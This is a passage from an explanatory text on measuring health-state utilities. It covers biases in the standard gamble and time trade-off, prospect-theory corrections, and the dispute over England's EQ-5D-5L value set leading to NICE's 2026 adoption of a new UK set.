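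A better test is whether removing the known biases makes the methods agree. If a person has a single value and each question distorts it predictably, correcting the distortions should make the answers agree. Doctor and colleagues report support for formulas that correct the standard gamble. This is evidence for stable values, at least for group averages. Schneider and colleagues' personal value sets also support stable values, since people's ratings and weights predicted most of their later choices between health states. People who made up each answer on the spot would not be so consistent, but the participants could have formed their views early in the survey and then stuck to them.

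*Bias in Utility Assessments*, a follow-up to Hershey and Schoemaker's experiment, found that the bias varied in size and direction with the probabilities and outcomes in the gamble. Showing people explicit starting numbers could also change its direction. This bias is hard to correct for, because each version of the question would need a different correction.

Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets by repeating the task, giving feedback and harshly penalizing inconsistency. Both sides can cite this result, because practice may have helped people discover what they already wanted, or the penalties may have taught them to form a consistent preference they didn't have before. Either way, patients choosing a cancer treatment don't get this kind of practice.

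The two views probably apply to different questions. Most people know without an interview that they prefer slight pain to severe pain, but few have considered how many years of life they would give up to keep their voice. Spetzler's executives likewise had no company risk policy to consult when he asked them for one. Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, but those are the ones people hire analysts for.

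If values are stable, an interviewer should look for the least biased question, say as little as possible that could influence the answer, and treat conflicting answers as measurement error to average or correct. If people construct their values, no question is neutral, and averaging two conflicting answers may produce a number the person would never endorse. In that case, the interviewer should explain the options in more than one way, show the person where their answers conflict, and help them work out which answer they can defend. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended this approach for surveys on the value of the environment. They wanted survey designers to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects", with multiattribute utility theory as the framework.

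Someone who helps people form their values has more influence over the result than someone who is only uncovering existing values should have. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw that this creates a problem for informed consent. Under the usual model, the doctor supplies the facts and the patient supplies the values. If the patient forms those values during the conversation, the doctor is helping to shape them, whether or not either of them notices. MacLean thought that doctors should do this deliberately and at greater length than they normally do, without dominating the patient, but he had no simple rules for telling help from domination.

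## Can biased answers be corrected?

Analysts have tried to correct biased answers in three ways. They ask a question that the bias does not affect, adjust the answer afterwards with a formula, or show people where their answers conflict and let them revise.

### Comparing two gambles

The standard gamble compares a certain outcome with a risky one, and the certainty seems to cause part of the bias. People treat a sure thing as special, and they distort probabilities most near 0 and 1. In 1986 McCord and de Neufville proposed making both options risky. In a health interview, one option could be a 35 per cent chance of living in some state of health, and otherwise death. The other would be a chance r of full health, and otherwise death. The interviewer varies r until the person is indifferent between the two. At that point 0.35 × U = r, so the utility of the state, U, is r/0.35.

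The change makes a large difference. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (2005), Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues asked economics students in Murcia to value 24 years with moderate pain, moderate anxiety and some trouble walking and washing. In the standard gamble, the median answer was 0.68. When both options were gambles, the median r was 0.17, which gives a utility of 0.49.

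Probability weighting can still affect the lower figure. If w(p) is the weight a person gives to a probability p, the utility is w(r)/w(0.35), and the distortion cancels only if the weighting changes both probabilities by the same proportion. Under the average weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, people treat 0.17 as 0.241 and 0.35 as 0.345. The utility would then be 0.70, not 0.49.

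### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, found a question in which the weights cancel. They asked people to imagine having symptoms of one of two diseases and choosing an operation before anyone could tell which disease they had. The usual operation gave 5 more years of life with the first disease and 6 with the second. A new operation gave 2 years with the first disease and Y with the second. Participants said how large Y had to be for the two operations to be equally good. The researchers then replaced the 6 with that answer and asked again, repeating this until they had four answers.

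Suppose a person answers 11 and then 17. Let t be the weight this person gives to having the first disease, s the weight for the second, and u(n) the utility of living n years. The first answer means that:

t × u(5) + s × u(6) = t × u(2) + s × u(11)

Rearranging gives s × [u(11) − u(6)] = t × [u(5) − u(2)]. In the same way, the second answer gives s × [u(17) − u(11)] = t × [u(5) − u(2)]. The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too, and dividing both by s leaves:

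u(17) − u(11) = u(11) − u(6)

Going from 11 years to 17 is therefore worth as much as going from 6 to 11, whether s and t are correct probabilities, distorted ones, or numbers that neither the analyst nor the client knows. The participants in this experiment never learned the exact odds, only that about two-thirds of older people with these symptoms had the first disease and that the share was probably smaller among people their own age.

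The weights must stay the same across questions. In prospect theory, a weight can depend on which outcome is better and on whether an outcome counts as a gain or a loss, so the second disease must always have the better outcome, and the answers must not cross the person's reference point. Scale compatibility also cancels if it is equally strong in every question.

The average answers of the 41 people in the analysis were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and 31.5 years a utility of 1, the three lengths in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Twenty of these people also compared living each of these three lengths for certain with a gamble between their longest life and 6 years. They named the chance of the longest life that would make the gamble as good as the certain length. Under expected utility they should have said 25, 50 and 75 per cent, but on average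 they said 54, 70 and 88 per cent.

In a parallel experiment with money, answers to the questions about chances again overstated people's caution, but by less than they had for years of life. The trade-off method produced similar curves for money and years of life. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that people seem more cautious about their lives mainly because they depart further from expected utility when life is at stake, not because extra years lose their value faster than extra money.

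The method's drawback is that each answer becomes part of the next question, so any error in it carries over. If the errors are independent and equally large, the ninth value has three times the error of the first. The questions are also harder. The researchers dropped nine of the original 54 people, mostly because their answers made no sense or were incomplete, and four more because no number of years was high enough for them in the last question. About a fifth of participants across the two experiments added the same amount every time, which may have been their real preference or a way to get through the task. An analyst can catch some errors by repeating the series with other figures replacing the 5 and the 2, since both series should show the same pattern.

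The method also needs an outcome that the interviewer can adjust in small steps, such as years or money, which isn't possible with the loss of a voice. The trade-off method can measure the utility of years of life, but researchers usually still need a standard gamble or a time trade-off to measure the utility of a state of health.

### A formula for the standard gamble

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed keeping the familiar questions and correcting the answers. Suppose someone in a standard gamble treats the health state, with utility U, as their starting point, so recovery is a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U. If losses count L times as much as gains, the person is indifferent when:

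w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = L × w⁻(1 − p) × U

Here w⁺ is the weight for the probability of a gain and w⁻ the weight for the probability of a loss. Solving for U gives the correction:

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + L × w⁻(1 − p)]

For someone who takes probabilities at face value and has an L of 1, this reduces to the usual rule, U = p. For everyone else, the analyst needs estimates of L and the probability weights. Tversky and Kahneman estimated L at 2.25 in 1992. Their weights follow the curve w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c), where a c of 1 means no distortion. They estimated c at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

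For a patient who is indifferent at a 90 per cent chance of full health, the weight of that chance is 0.712, and the weight of the 10 per cent chance of death is 0.170. Multiplying 0.170 by 2.25 gives 0.383, so the corrected utility is 0.712 / (0.712 + 0.383) = 0.65.

| Stated chance | Corrected utility |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |

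These adjustments are large enough to change which treatment is better. Curing a state is worth 0.10 QALYs a year if its utility is 0.90, but 0.35 if its utility is 0.65. In the larynx example at the start, surgery was worth 0.48 and radiation 0.35 to the patient who was indifferent at 0.8. With the corrected utility of 0.51, surgery is worth only 0.31, so radiation is the better choice.

### Does the correction make the methods agree?

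Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker applied the formula to the old gap between the answers people give when asked for a chance and when asked for a sure outcome, and the gap disappeared. The result is more convincing because they used the 1992 estimates instead of fitting new ones to their own participants.

The comparison in Murcia was harder. The 65 students answered five types of question in separate sessions at least a week apart. Three types compared a certain outcome with a gamble, and two compared one gamble with another. Two health states and three lengths of life gave 60 comparisons between pairs of question types.

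| How the researchers calculated the utilities | Significant differences, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, every year equally valuable | 44 |
| Prospect theory with the 1992 estimates | 33 |
| Prospect theory with estimates fitted to these students | 15 |

The last row makes the theory look better than it should, since the researchers chose those estimates to make the differences as small as possible. With the 1992 estimates, the correction goes too far. In the example of 24 years in moderate pain, it lowers the standard gamble value from 0.68 to 0.40 and raises the two-gamble value from 0.49 to 0.70, so the gap widens and the two-gamble value becomes the higher one. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspected that these students overweighted small chances less than the 1992 estimates imply.

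They also found that the two methods with gambles on both sides gave results that did not differ significantly under plain expected utility. That suggests using such questions and leaving the answers uncorrected. But the agreement disappeared when the researchers fitted a curve to the value of years of life instead of counting every year as equally valuable.

Another possible test is whether the corrected answers agree with the time trade-off. *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004) analysed the answers of 43 healthy people about six states of rheumatoid arthritis, using three versions of the correction. In the version above, the person takes the state of arthritis as the starting point, so recovery is a gain and death is a loss, and a stated 0.90 becomes 0.65. In the second, the person takes death as the starting point,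 so every outcome is a gain, U = w⁺(p), and 0.90 becomes 0.71. In the third, the person takes full health as the starting point, so every outcome is a loss, U = 1 − w⁻(1 − p), and 0.90 becomes 0.83.

The version in which everything is a gain agreed best with the time trade-off, but the researchers considered it wrong because people seldom think of themselves as starting from immediate death, and because the instructions had asked them to imagine being in the health state. The version they preferred on theoretical grounds gave values clearly below those from the time trade-off, so they concluded that the time trade-off gives values that are too high. On average these people valued years almost equally, so there was little to lower the time trade-off values and offset loss aversion and scale compatibility. This contradicts Bleichrodt's suggestion that the errors in the time trade-off roughly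 cancel. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the correction that the study was meant to test. Someone who trusted the time trade-off could read the same results as evidence that the preferred correction goes too far.

Doctor and colleagues used rating scales as the benchmark. A person's rating of one health state depends on which other states are on the list, but the lists differ between studies, so the researchers expected these distortions to average out over many of them. Among 1,318 respondents, ratings were 0.23 standard deviations lower than standard gamble values. Correcting the gamble values reduced the difference to 0.01. The corrected values therefore matched ratings that also matched time trade-off values, which is hard to reconcile with the arthritis results.

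The researchers corrected each study's average rather than each person's answer, which is a weakness of this analysis. Because the formula is curved, the two methods can give very different results. If half of a group answers 0.80 and the other half 1.00, correcting the average of 0.90 gives 0.65, while correcting each answer and then averaging gives 0.76.

### Measuring each person's biases

In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) measured loss aversion, probability weighting and the value of years separately for each of 99 students in Rotterdam, instead of using population estimates. They used a version of the trade-off method that l'Haridon, van Dolder and their colleagues had extended to cover losses as well as gains. The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and valued three health states by both standard methods. Two students refused to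 give up any years, which left 97.

| State | Time trade-off, raw | Standard gamble, raw | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 31221 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 32341 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The raw gaps were statistically significant for all three states, but none remained so after correction. The corrected answers were more scattered, which makes a real difference harder to detect, but the gaps also shrank by more than two-thirds. The correction worked only when it closely followed each student's own answers. When the researchers instead summarised each student's biases with smooth standard curves, such as the 1992 formula for weights, gaps of about 0.1 remained.

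However, the values on which the methods agreed are hard to believe. State 21211 means slight trouble with walking and usual activities but no other problems. A value of 0.49 means that 20 years in that state are slightly worse than 10 years in full health. The Dutch value set puts the same state at 0.876. Part of the difference comes from the sample, since the students' raw time trade-off value was already low at 0.67, but the correction moved it further from the Dutch value. Agreement between the methods therefore doesn't show that the corrected values are right.

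*Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) applied the individual approach to 150 members of the general public and extended it to states worse than dead. The approach can therefore be used outside a student laboratory, though every respondent has to answer a second set of questions, about their attitudes to time and loss.

### What a correction takes for granted

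Most studies do not have those extra answers, so they must use averages from other studies, which can fit individuals poorly. Among the Rotterdam students, the median loss aversion factor was 2, close to the 1992 estimate, but the middle half ranged from 1.0 to 3.5, and 13 per cent gave gains more weight than losses. If we keep the 1992 probability weights and change only this factor, a stated 0.90 is corrected to 0.81 with a factor of 1.0 and to 0.54 with a factor of 3.5. The students also distorted probabilities much less than the 1992 estimates imply, with median curve values of 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses.

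*Time preference bias in Time Trade Off* reports a similar problem with corrections for people who care less about later years. One check on the time trade-off is whether people give up the same share of a long life as of a short one. The answers passed this check before correction and after a correction based on each person's own attitude to time. They failed it when the researchers applied standard discount rates to everyone. Correcting answers with averages taken from other people may thus introduce new errors.

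A national value set only has to reflect the public's average, so some of these errors may cancel out. When a doctor advises one patient, there are no other people's answers to offset that patient's errors.

The reference point is even less certain than the size of the biases. The formula used by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker is valid only if people's reference point is the health state in the question, and the corrected value for a stated 0.90 ranges from 0.65 to 0.83 depending on which reference point is chosen. The main argument for using the health state in the question is that it stays fixed while the interviewer varies the gamble. But in some research on the standard gamble, people seem to have used full health instead, and Lipman and colleagues knew of no study of the reference point in the time trade-off. Reference points could also differ between people or change during an interview.

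All of this rests on prospect theory, which has its own critics. Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, fitted the theory to experimental choices and concluded that it needs to explain the data much better than it does. Other researchers have reported that loss aversion disappears when stakes are small. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, replied that those studies may have confused loss aversion with other parts of the theory. The dispute about small stakes matters less for health, because the standard gamble involves a risk of death.

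One can object that an analyst has no authority to override a patient's answer, however accurate the correction. A patient who is indifferent at 0.90 has said they would accept at most a 10 per cent risk of death for a cure. An analyst who corrects this to 0.65 and then applies expected utility will recommend any operation with a risk below 35 per cent, even though the patient has just refused any risk above 10 per cent.

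The defence of correction is that the patient wanted help with the decision, and a doctor who follows a distorted answer does not serve them well. This is persuasive for probability weighting, since few people, on reflection, would want a doctor to treat a 90 per cent chance as if it were 71 per cent. The argument is weaker for loss aversion. A patient may know that they dread losing the life they have more than they long for a cure, and may want the decision to respect that. Lipman and colleagues state that they do not claim loss aversion is irrational. If it is part of what the patient values, correcting for it removes something that should have been kept.

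### Letting people revise their answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, who devised the formula, recommended corrected utilities only where an interactive session to deal with the biases is impossible. Wakker and Deneffe likewise thought that an analyst who finds a conflict should ask the client to resolve it. They cite a 1994 comparison of assessment programs by Kimbrough and Weber, in which clients found the questioning more acceptable when they learned of their inconsistencies and could change their answers. This is evidence that people like the procedure, but it does not establish that the revised answers are more accurate.

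A computer could find many of the conflicts during the interview. In Rotterdam, 29 of the 97 students gave some state a lower value than another state that was no better in any respect. A program could show the student both states at once and ask which is worse. The results hardly changed when the researchers left these students out, but a doctor still has to treat a patient whose answers conflict.

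Asking people about their answers can also separate mistakes from unusual views. In Murcia, the researchers excluded 19 of the 65 students from the analysis of the worse state because their choices implied that they did not always want more years in it. Some may have misunderstood the task, but others may have meant it, since a long life in a bad state can seem worse than a short one. A follow-up question could have shown which answers to keep. The excluded students had the lowest utilities, so dropping them made the state look better than the whole group thought it was.

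Giving people a chance to revise their answers does not seem to be enough. In the arthritis study, participants could change earlier answers at any time, and the program prompted them to confirm each final choice. The standard gamble still gave higher values than the time trade-off. Nobody had shown the participants that their answers to the two methods disagreed, so they had little reason to change either.

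But the interviewer has to know which disagreements are errors. Someone whose answers give 0.9 by the standard gamble and 0.7 by the time trade-off may care more about the near future. Before asking them to change anything, the interviewer would need to know how they value years of life, which the time trade-off measures. No such preference could explain why Howard's imaginary interviewee gave $40 two different utilities.

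Asking people to revise conflicting answers also has limits. It can't reveal a bias that affects all of a person's answers in the same way, and someone who wants to finish the interview may just change one answer to match another. An interviewer who explains a conflict may also unintentionally suggest which answer to change. Still, the person decides how to resolve the conflict, rather than an analyst applying a formula afterwards.

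No official body appears to use values corrected for loss aversion or probability weighting. The Norwegian and UK value sets both start from ordinary time trade-off scoring. The 2026 UK survey did let respondents flag answers they no longer agreed with, which is a mild form of revision.

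## What went wrong in England's health valuation survey?

Correcting an answer for loss aversion or probability weighting makes sense only if the person understood the question and tried to answer it. In the survey behind England's 2018 value set for the five-level EQ-5D, some respondents probably did not, and NICE never adopted the value set.

Nancy Devlin and her colleagues based the set on interviews with 996 people in their homes. Each person answered ten time trade-off questions and made seven choices between pairs of health states. The team left out people whose answers were grossly inconsistent or whose personal details were missing, and fitted a model to the answers of the other 912.

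The values were much higher than those in the three-level set from the 1990s, which NICE was using. The worst state had a value of −0.285 instead of −0.594, and 5 per cent of states were rated worse than dead, compared with over a third in the old set. In one case study, moving to the five-level version cut a treatment's estimated benefit by 87 per cent. A value set can affect hundreds of decisions over several decades, so the Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent audit. Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020) report what they found in the raw answers and computer code in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*.

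### The audit

The time trade-off questions covered 86 of the 3,125 states, less than 3 per cent. The choices covered more states, but only 0.01 per cent of the possible pairs. More than half of the people approached did not take part. The survey team had discarded all information about them, so the auditors could not tell whether they differed from the people who took part.

Only about 10 per cent of participants reported serious difficulty understanding the time trade-off questions, but 54 per cent found it hard to decide when the two lives were equally good. That is not unusual, since 60 per cent said the same when researchers tested the composite version in Rotterdam. The answers participants gave were more worrying than the difficulty they reported.

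| Sign of trouble in the time trade-off answers | Everyone in the original data | The 912 people in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to all ten questions | 2% | 0% |
| Fewer than five different answers | 31% | 26% |
| Only whole numbers of years | 36% | 35% |
| Some other state valued below the worst state | 29% | 26% |
| Some other state valued below or equal to the worst state | 67% | 64% |
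| More than a fifth of states valued inconsistently | 52% | 47% |

The auditors counted an answer as inconsistent if a person valued a health state the same as, or higher than, a clearly better one. Between 52 and 94 per cent of people gave at least one problematic answer, depending on what counts as a problem. The higher figure includes people who merely gave two states the same value or answered in whole years.

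People who said they found the trade-off difficult gave better answers. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to give fewer than five different answers, and they did significantly better on six of the auditors' nine other signs. The only explanation the auditors could think of was effort. Weighing seven healthy years against ten years in pain is hard, but someone who clicks through the questions without seriously trying can truthfully say it was easy. If they are right, a survey that dropped everyone who reported difficulty would lose some of its best respondents.

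The auditors also criticised how Devlin's team turned the answers into 3,125 values. The team estimated the model's unknown numbers with a program that repeatedly draws possible values, with each draw depending on the one before. The estimates are reliable only once the draws settle into a stable pattern, which statisticians call convergence, and the team's draws had not converged.

One reason the program did not converge was that the model expressed each loss of health as the square of a number, so that the loss could never be negative. A loss of 0.09 can come from 0.3 or −0.3, and the draws kept jumping between the two. Another reason was that the model divided people into three groups and multiplied all the losses by a different factor for each group. Doubling every loss and halving all three factors gives the same predictions, so the survey answers cannot determine the size of either.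 The auditors added a restriction to fix this and ran the program for 60,000 rounds instead of the original 7,000, but it still did not converge.

### The reply

Devlin's team replied in *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England* (van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues, 2020). All five authors belong to the EuroQol Group, which developed the questionnaire and the interview protocol. They argued that many of the "problematic" answers could be sincere. The time trade-off moves in steps of half a year, so someone who would never give up more than two years out of ten has only five possible answers for ten states, and has to give some states the same value. Another person may consider both 44444 and 55555 so bad that they give each the lowest value the question allows, −1.

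This is a good answer to the 94 per cent figure, and it also weakens the 47 per cent figure. But it does not explain why 29 per cent of people valued some other health state strictly below the one with extreme problems in every dimension.

The auditors had reported that 47 per cent of people in the new survey had many inconsistencies, compared with 24 per cent in the survey behind the three-level set. Van Hout and colleagues pointed out that the 24 per cent left out everyone the 1990s researchers had excluded before modelling. Counting everyone, and not counting ties, they found at least one inconsistency in 75 per cent of people in the old survey and 57 per cent in the new one. People in the old survey had more chances to be inconsistent, because they valued twelve states with the time trade-off and people in the new survey valued ten. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to argue that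 the old data were better.

The reply on coverage was that a design has to let researchers estimate the model, and that doing so does not require asking about a large share of the states. Another health questionnaire describes 18,000 states, and its value set is based on 249 of them.

The researchers' main defence was that mistakes average out. They compared each answer with the value their model predicted and found errors of about the same size in both directions, even among the inconsistent answers. But this shows only that the model's predictions lie in the middle of the answers. If interviewers had skipped the explanation of states worse than dead, most people's answers for severe states would have been too high, and the errors could still have been about the same size in both directions.

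The two sides also disagreed about mild states. The model treated an answer of 1, which means full health, as if the true value might be higher, although the scale allows nothing better. The auditors said this made the values of mild states too high. Van Hout and colleagues replied that people can only err downwards near the top of the scale, so the plain average is too low. In their figures for the five mildest states, the model's values are 0.05 to 0.08 above the average answers, though close to the medians.

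This small difference has a large effect on the value of curing a mild problem. For slight trouble with walking, the average answer was 0.89 and the model's value was 0.942. Curing it is worth 0.11 QALYs a year using the average answer and 0.058, about half as much, using the model's value.

### The outside experts and NICE's decision

The health economist Werner Brouwer, one of the outside experts NICE asked for advice, concluded in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England* that the time trade-off answers did not adequately reflect the public's preferences. He thought nobody could tell whether the finished value set did, because there is no gold standard to compare it with. A simple model of the time trade-off answers alone put the worst state at about 0, out of line with comparable countries. Adding the choices helped to bring it down to −0.285, but the choices did not involve death. Brouwer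 compared using both methods to owning two watches that disagree, since nobody knows whether the average is closer to the right time.

He also learned why the published papers had described only one final model. Devlin's team had wanted to report several, but its steering group, which included officials from NICE and the health department, had "very firmly rejected" the idea. The group wanted to avoid uncertainty and gaming by users of the value set. Reporting only one model probably made the dispute worse, because readers could not see how much the values depended on the choice of model.

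Fiebig (2019), in *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L*, sorted the criticisms by how much they mattered. He agreed that the model handled answers of 1 incorrectly, but noted that the auditors had not shown that any of the problems they found led to substantial bias. He also doubted that the complicated model was worth the trouble. A value set needs only one value for each state, so the differences between groups of people disappear from the final result anyway. He calculated some values from a simpler model that the team had also fitted:

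| Model | State 22222 | State 33333 | State 44444 | State 55555 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.703 | 0.595 | −0.094 | −0.284 |
| Simpler | 0.706 | 0.597 | −0.100 | −0.235 |

The failure to converge was therefore a serious fault, but it probably had little effect on the values, except perhaps those at the bottom of the scale.

Fiebig was more concerned than Devlin's team about how few health states the survey covered, because two Australian studies had found that the losses from separate health problems do not simply add up. In those studies, the first dimension to reach its worst level lowered a state's value a lot, and each additional one lowered it by less. The English survey was not designed to detect this pattern.

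Both experts advised a new survey and recommended keeping the three-level set in the meantime. Brouwer wanted to keep it for consistency, because NICE would otherwise have to change its values twice within a few years. He added that the 2018 set might still be right, and that a new one might not differ much. He also wanted NICE to set realistic standards for the data before anyone collected them, because no survey would pass if critics could keep tightening the standards afterwards.

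NICE did not adopt the 2018 set. It told companies to convert patients' answers from the five-level questionnaire into equivalent values from the three-level set. Van Hout and colleagues objected that this meant going back to a cruder questionnaire and to values more than 20 years old, which had never been audited in this way.

### The interviewers

The EuroQol Group checked the English interviews against rules it introduced later. According to Brouwer, it would have kept only 138 of the 998 interviews under those rules. The main faults were that interviewers had not followed the protocol and that answers varied with the interviewer. Almost 40 per cent of answers were exactly 1, 0.5 or 0, which are among the easiest values to reach in the task. Few people valued any state as worse than dead, possibly because of how interviewers had explained that part of the question.

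In a study in China, the consistency of people's answers varied with who interviewed them. Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017), in *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, analysed 1,296 interviews by 20 interviewers who used the same early protocol. For one interviewer, the estimated ratio of severely inconsistent to fully consistent respondents was about seven times that of a typical interviewer. The estimate is rough because only 74 people were severely inconsistent, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 times. Each interviewer also worked in a single city, so part of the gap may come from differences between the people they interviewed.

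Inconsistency became less common as interviewers gained experience. It was also less common when they spent longer on the practice example, in which the person imagines using a wheelchair. In China every interviewer did at least 50 interviews, but in England 48 interviewers shared about 1,000, or roughly 21 each. Many of the English interviewers must have finished while they were still learning.

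Researchers in Indonesia caught the problem while their survey was still under way. Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Employing quality control and feedback to the EQ-5D-5L valuation protocol*, describe a program that flags an interview for any of these reasons:

- The interviewer spent less than three minutes on the wheelchair example.
- The interviewer did not use the example to explain states worse than dead.
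- The person finished all the time trade-off questions in less than five minutes.
- The person valued some other state at least 0.5 below the worst one.

The program flagged 59 per cent of the first 98 interviews. The team discarded all 98, retrained the interviewers for a day in each city, and then sent them regular feedback. The program flagged 6 of the next 168 interviews, or 3.6 per cent.

That overstates the improvement, because most of the flags measure what the interviewer does. Interviewers who know that the program times the wheelchair example will spend longer on it, whether or not the person understands any better. There was also no comparison group, and the interviewers would have improved somewhat with practice alone. But the answers changed too. People gave 28 per cent of the states a value of exactly 0 before the retraining and 4 per cent afterwards. The earlier zeros seem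 to have come largely from how the interviewers conducted the interviews, and no later correction for loss aversion would have removed them.

Better training does not make an interviewer neutral. Some Indonesian respondents believed that every word they spoke was a prayer, so they would not choose immediate death however bad the health state was. Interviewers told them they were being asked for their opinions, not their prayers. Some then gave answers that the interviewers considered appropriate. One woman changed an answer because her young daughter looked shocked when she chose death. It isn't obvious which of her two answers a value set should include.

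### Repairs to the protocol

The first surveys in several countries had similar faults, and the EuroQol Group stopped work on new value sets for a year while it revised the protocol. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off* (Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner, 2017) describes the first changes. Respondents now practised on a mild health state, a severe one and one that is hard to imagine before they answered the real questions. The software asked them to confirm each answer, and supervisors monitored the interviewers throughout.

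Ludwig and colleagues used this revised protocol with 200 people in Bielefeld and Hanover. Only 6 per cent failed to give the worst state the lowest value, compared with at least 20 per cent in the first surveys. Not all of this improvement is due to the protocol. There were only five interviewers, all academics, and 83 per cent of the participants had qualified for university or an equivalent college.

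The researchers tested three further changes on a randomly chosen half of the participants. This group first used cards to rank the ten states and death. During the time trade-off, they put aside any state they considered worse than dead and returned to those states at the end. Finally, the software showed them their ten states in the order their answers implied, and they could mark any answer they would reconsider. Marking an answer removed it from the data, and they could not give a new one.

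Forty of the 100 people marked at least one answer. Deleting these answers reduced the share of people with an inconsistency from 13 to 6 per cent, and the share of inconsistent answers from 1.4 to 0.7 per cent. Some reduction is almost inevitable when people can delete answers that look wrong to them. The average values did not change significantly, which supports van Hout and colleagues' claim that mistakes tend to average out, at least in a survey with few of them.

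The group with all three changes was slightly more consistent than the other group even before any answers were deleted, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The ranking task added about ten minutes and exhausted people, so the researchers dropped it and kept the other two changes for the main German survey. People liked being able to put severe states aside, and interviewers found it easier to explain one kind of question at a time.

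### The new UK survey

The team that prepared a new survey for the whole UK listed the published criticisms of the English one and wrote a response to each. In the team's 2023 protocol, Rowen and colleagues planned for about 13 interviewers to do around 100 interviews each. If the software flagged 40 per cent or more of an interviewer's work, the team would retrain the interviewer and drop their data. A separate group of experts would check the data at four points during the study, and then the analysis.

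For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 people between January and September 2023, 1,102 by video and 98 in person. They removed the answers that people said they would reconsider, and chose between statistical models using criteria set in advance. Those criteria made it harder to choose a model for producing values that looked right, which critics could suspect had happened with the 2018 set.

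| | Three-level set (1990s) | England (2018) | UK (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 3,395 | 996 | 1,200 |
| Share of states valued by time trade-off | 18% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Answers used | Time trade-off | Time trade-off and choices | Time trade-off |
| Value of the worst state | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |

Some of the old criticisms still apply. The survey covers only slightly more of the health states than its predecessor did. The protocol also kept an additive model, despite the Australian studies Fiebig had cited. He had also wanted to keep the choice tasks as a check on the time trade-off, but the steering group dropped them after the complaints about combining the two. And because the team recruited partly through social media and word of mouth, nobody can calculate a response rate. Quotas made the sample match the population in age, sex, ethnicity and social background,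 but people who volunteer for a video call about illness and death may differ from others in ways the quotas don't cover.

In the new set, the worst state is twice as far below zero as in the 2018 set. According to Fiebig, Devlin's team had expected a new survey to give much the same values as theirs. The difference at the bottom of the scale fits the suspicion that the English interviewers had not properly explained states worse than dead, but it doesn't prove it. *EQ-5D population norms for England* notes that the two sets also differ in the population surveyed, the kinds of question and the statistical model.

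### Adoption and its effects

The health minister Zubir Ahmed said in a parliamentary answer, *Medical Treatments*, that NICE had opened a consultation on the new set on 15 April 2026. NICE's *Case for adopting the new UK EQ-5D-5L value set* gave the age of the three-level values as one of its main reasons, because the population, medicine and public awareness of health had all changed since the early 1990s. It also cited the separate quality control team, which had checked that the analysis was free of errors and could be reproduced.

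NICE concluded that the new set reflects the public's current preferences more accurately. The checks show that interviewers followed the protocol and that the calculations are sound, but researchers still have no gold standard that could confirm the values. NICE confirmed the adoption in August 2026 and now recommends the set for its standard analyses of treatments for adults. The research group OHE, which owns the data behind the 2018 set, hoped the new one would end "a rather long-winded saga".

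Anxiety or depression and usual activities now affect a health state's value more than they did in the three-level set. The 2023 protocol had given changing attitudes to mental health as an example of why the old values might be out of date.

The larger effect is on the balance between extending life and improving it. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new values. Two of the three researchers had also carried out the audit.

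| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatments | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other treatments that lengthen life | 11 | Up in 7, down in 4 | Down in 7, up in 4 |
| Other treatments that only improve quality of life | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

Part of the explanation is that the three-level set subtracts an extra 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem in at least one dimension, which applies to 211 of its 243 states. Relieving a patient's only extreme problem therefore added 0.269 to the ordinary gain from treatment. The rest of the explanation is that the new values are higher on average and closer together.

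The 2018 set had shifted the balance in the same direction. Van Hout and colleagues believed that this shift had prompted the audit, and a survey designed to meet the auditors' criticisms has now produced it again. If the new values are right, the old ones, used while NICE waited, undervalued cancer treatments by about a tenth and overvalued treatments that only improve quality of life by roughly 60 per cent.

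## Whose values should be counted?

Researchers must decide whom to ask, whether to ask them about their own lives or other people's, and how to combine answers that disagree. Better interviewing and checking would not have settled these questions for England's survey.

### Patients or the public

NICE uses the values of the general public. Its Swedish counterpart, the Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency, prefers the values of people in the health state concerned. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviews 82 articles that argue for one side or the other.

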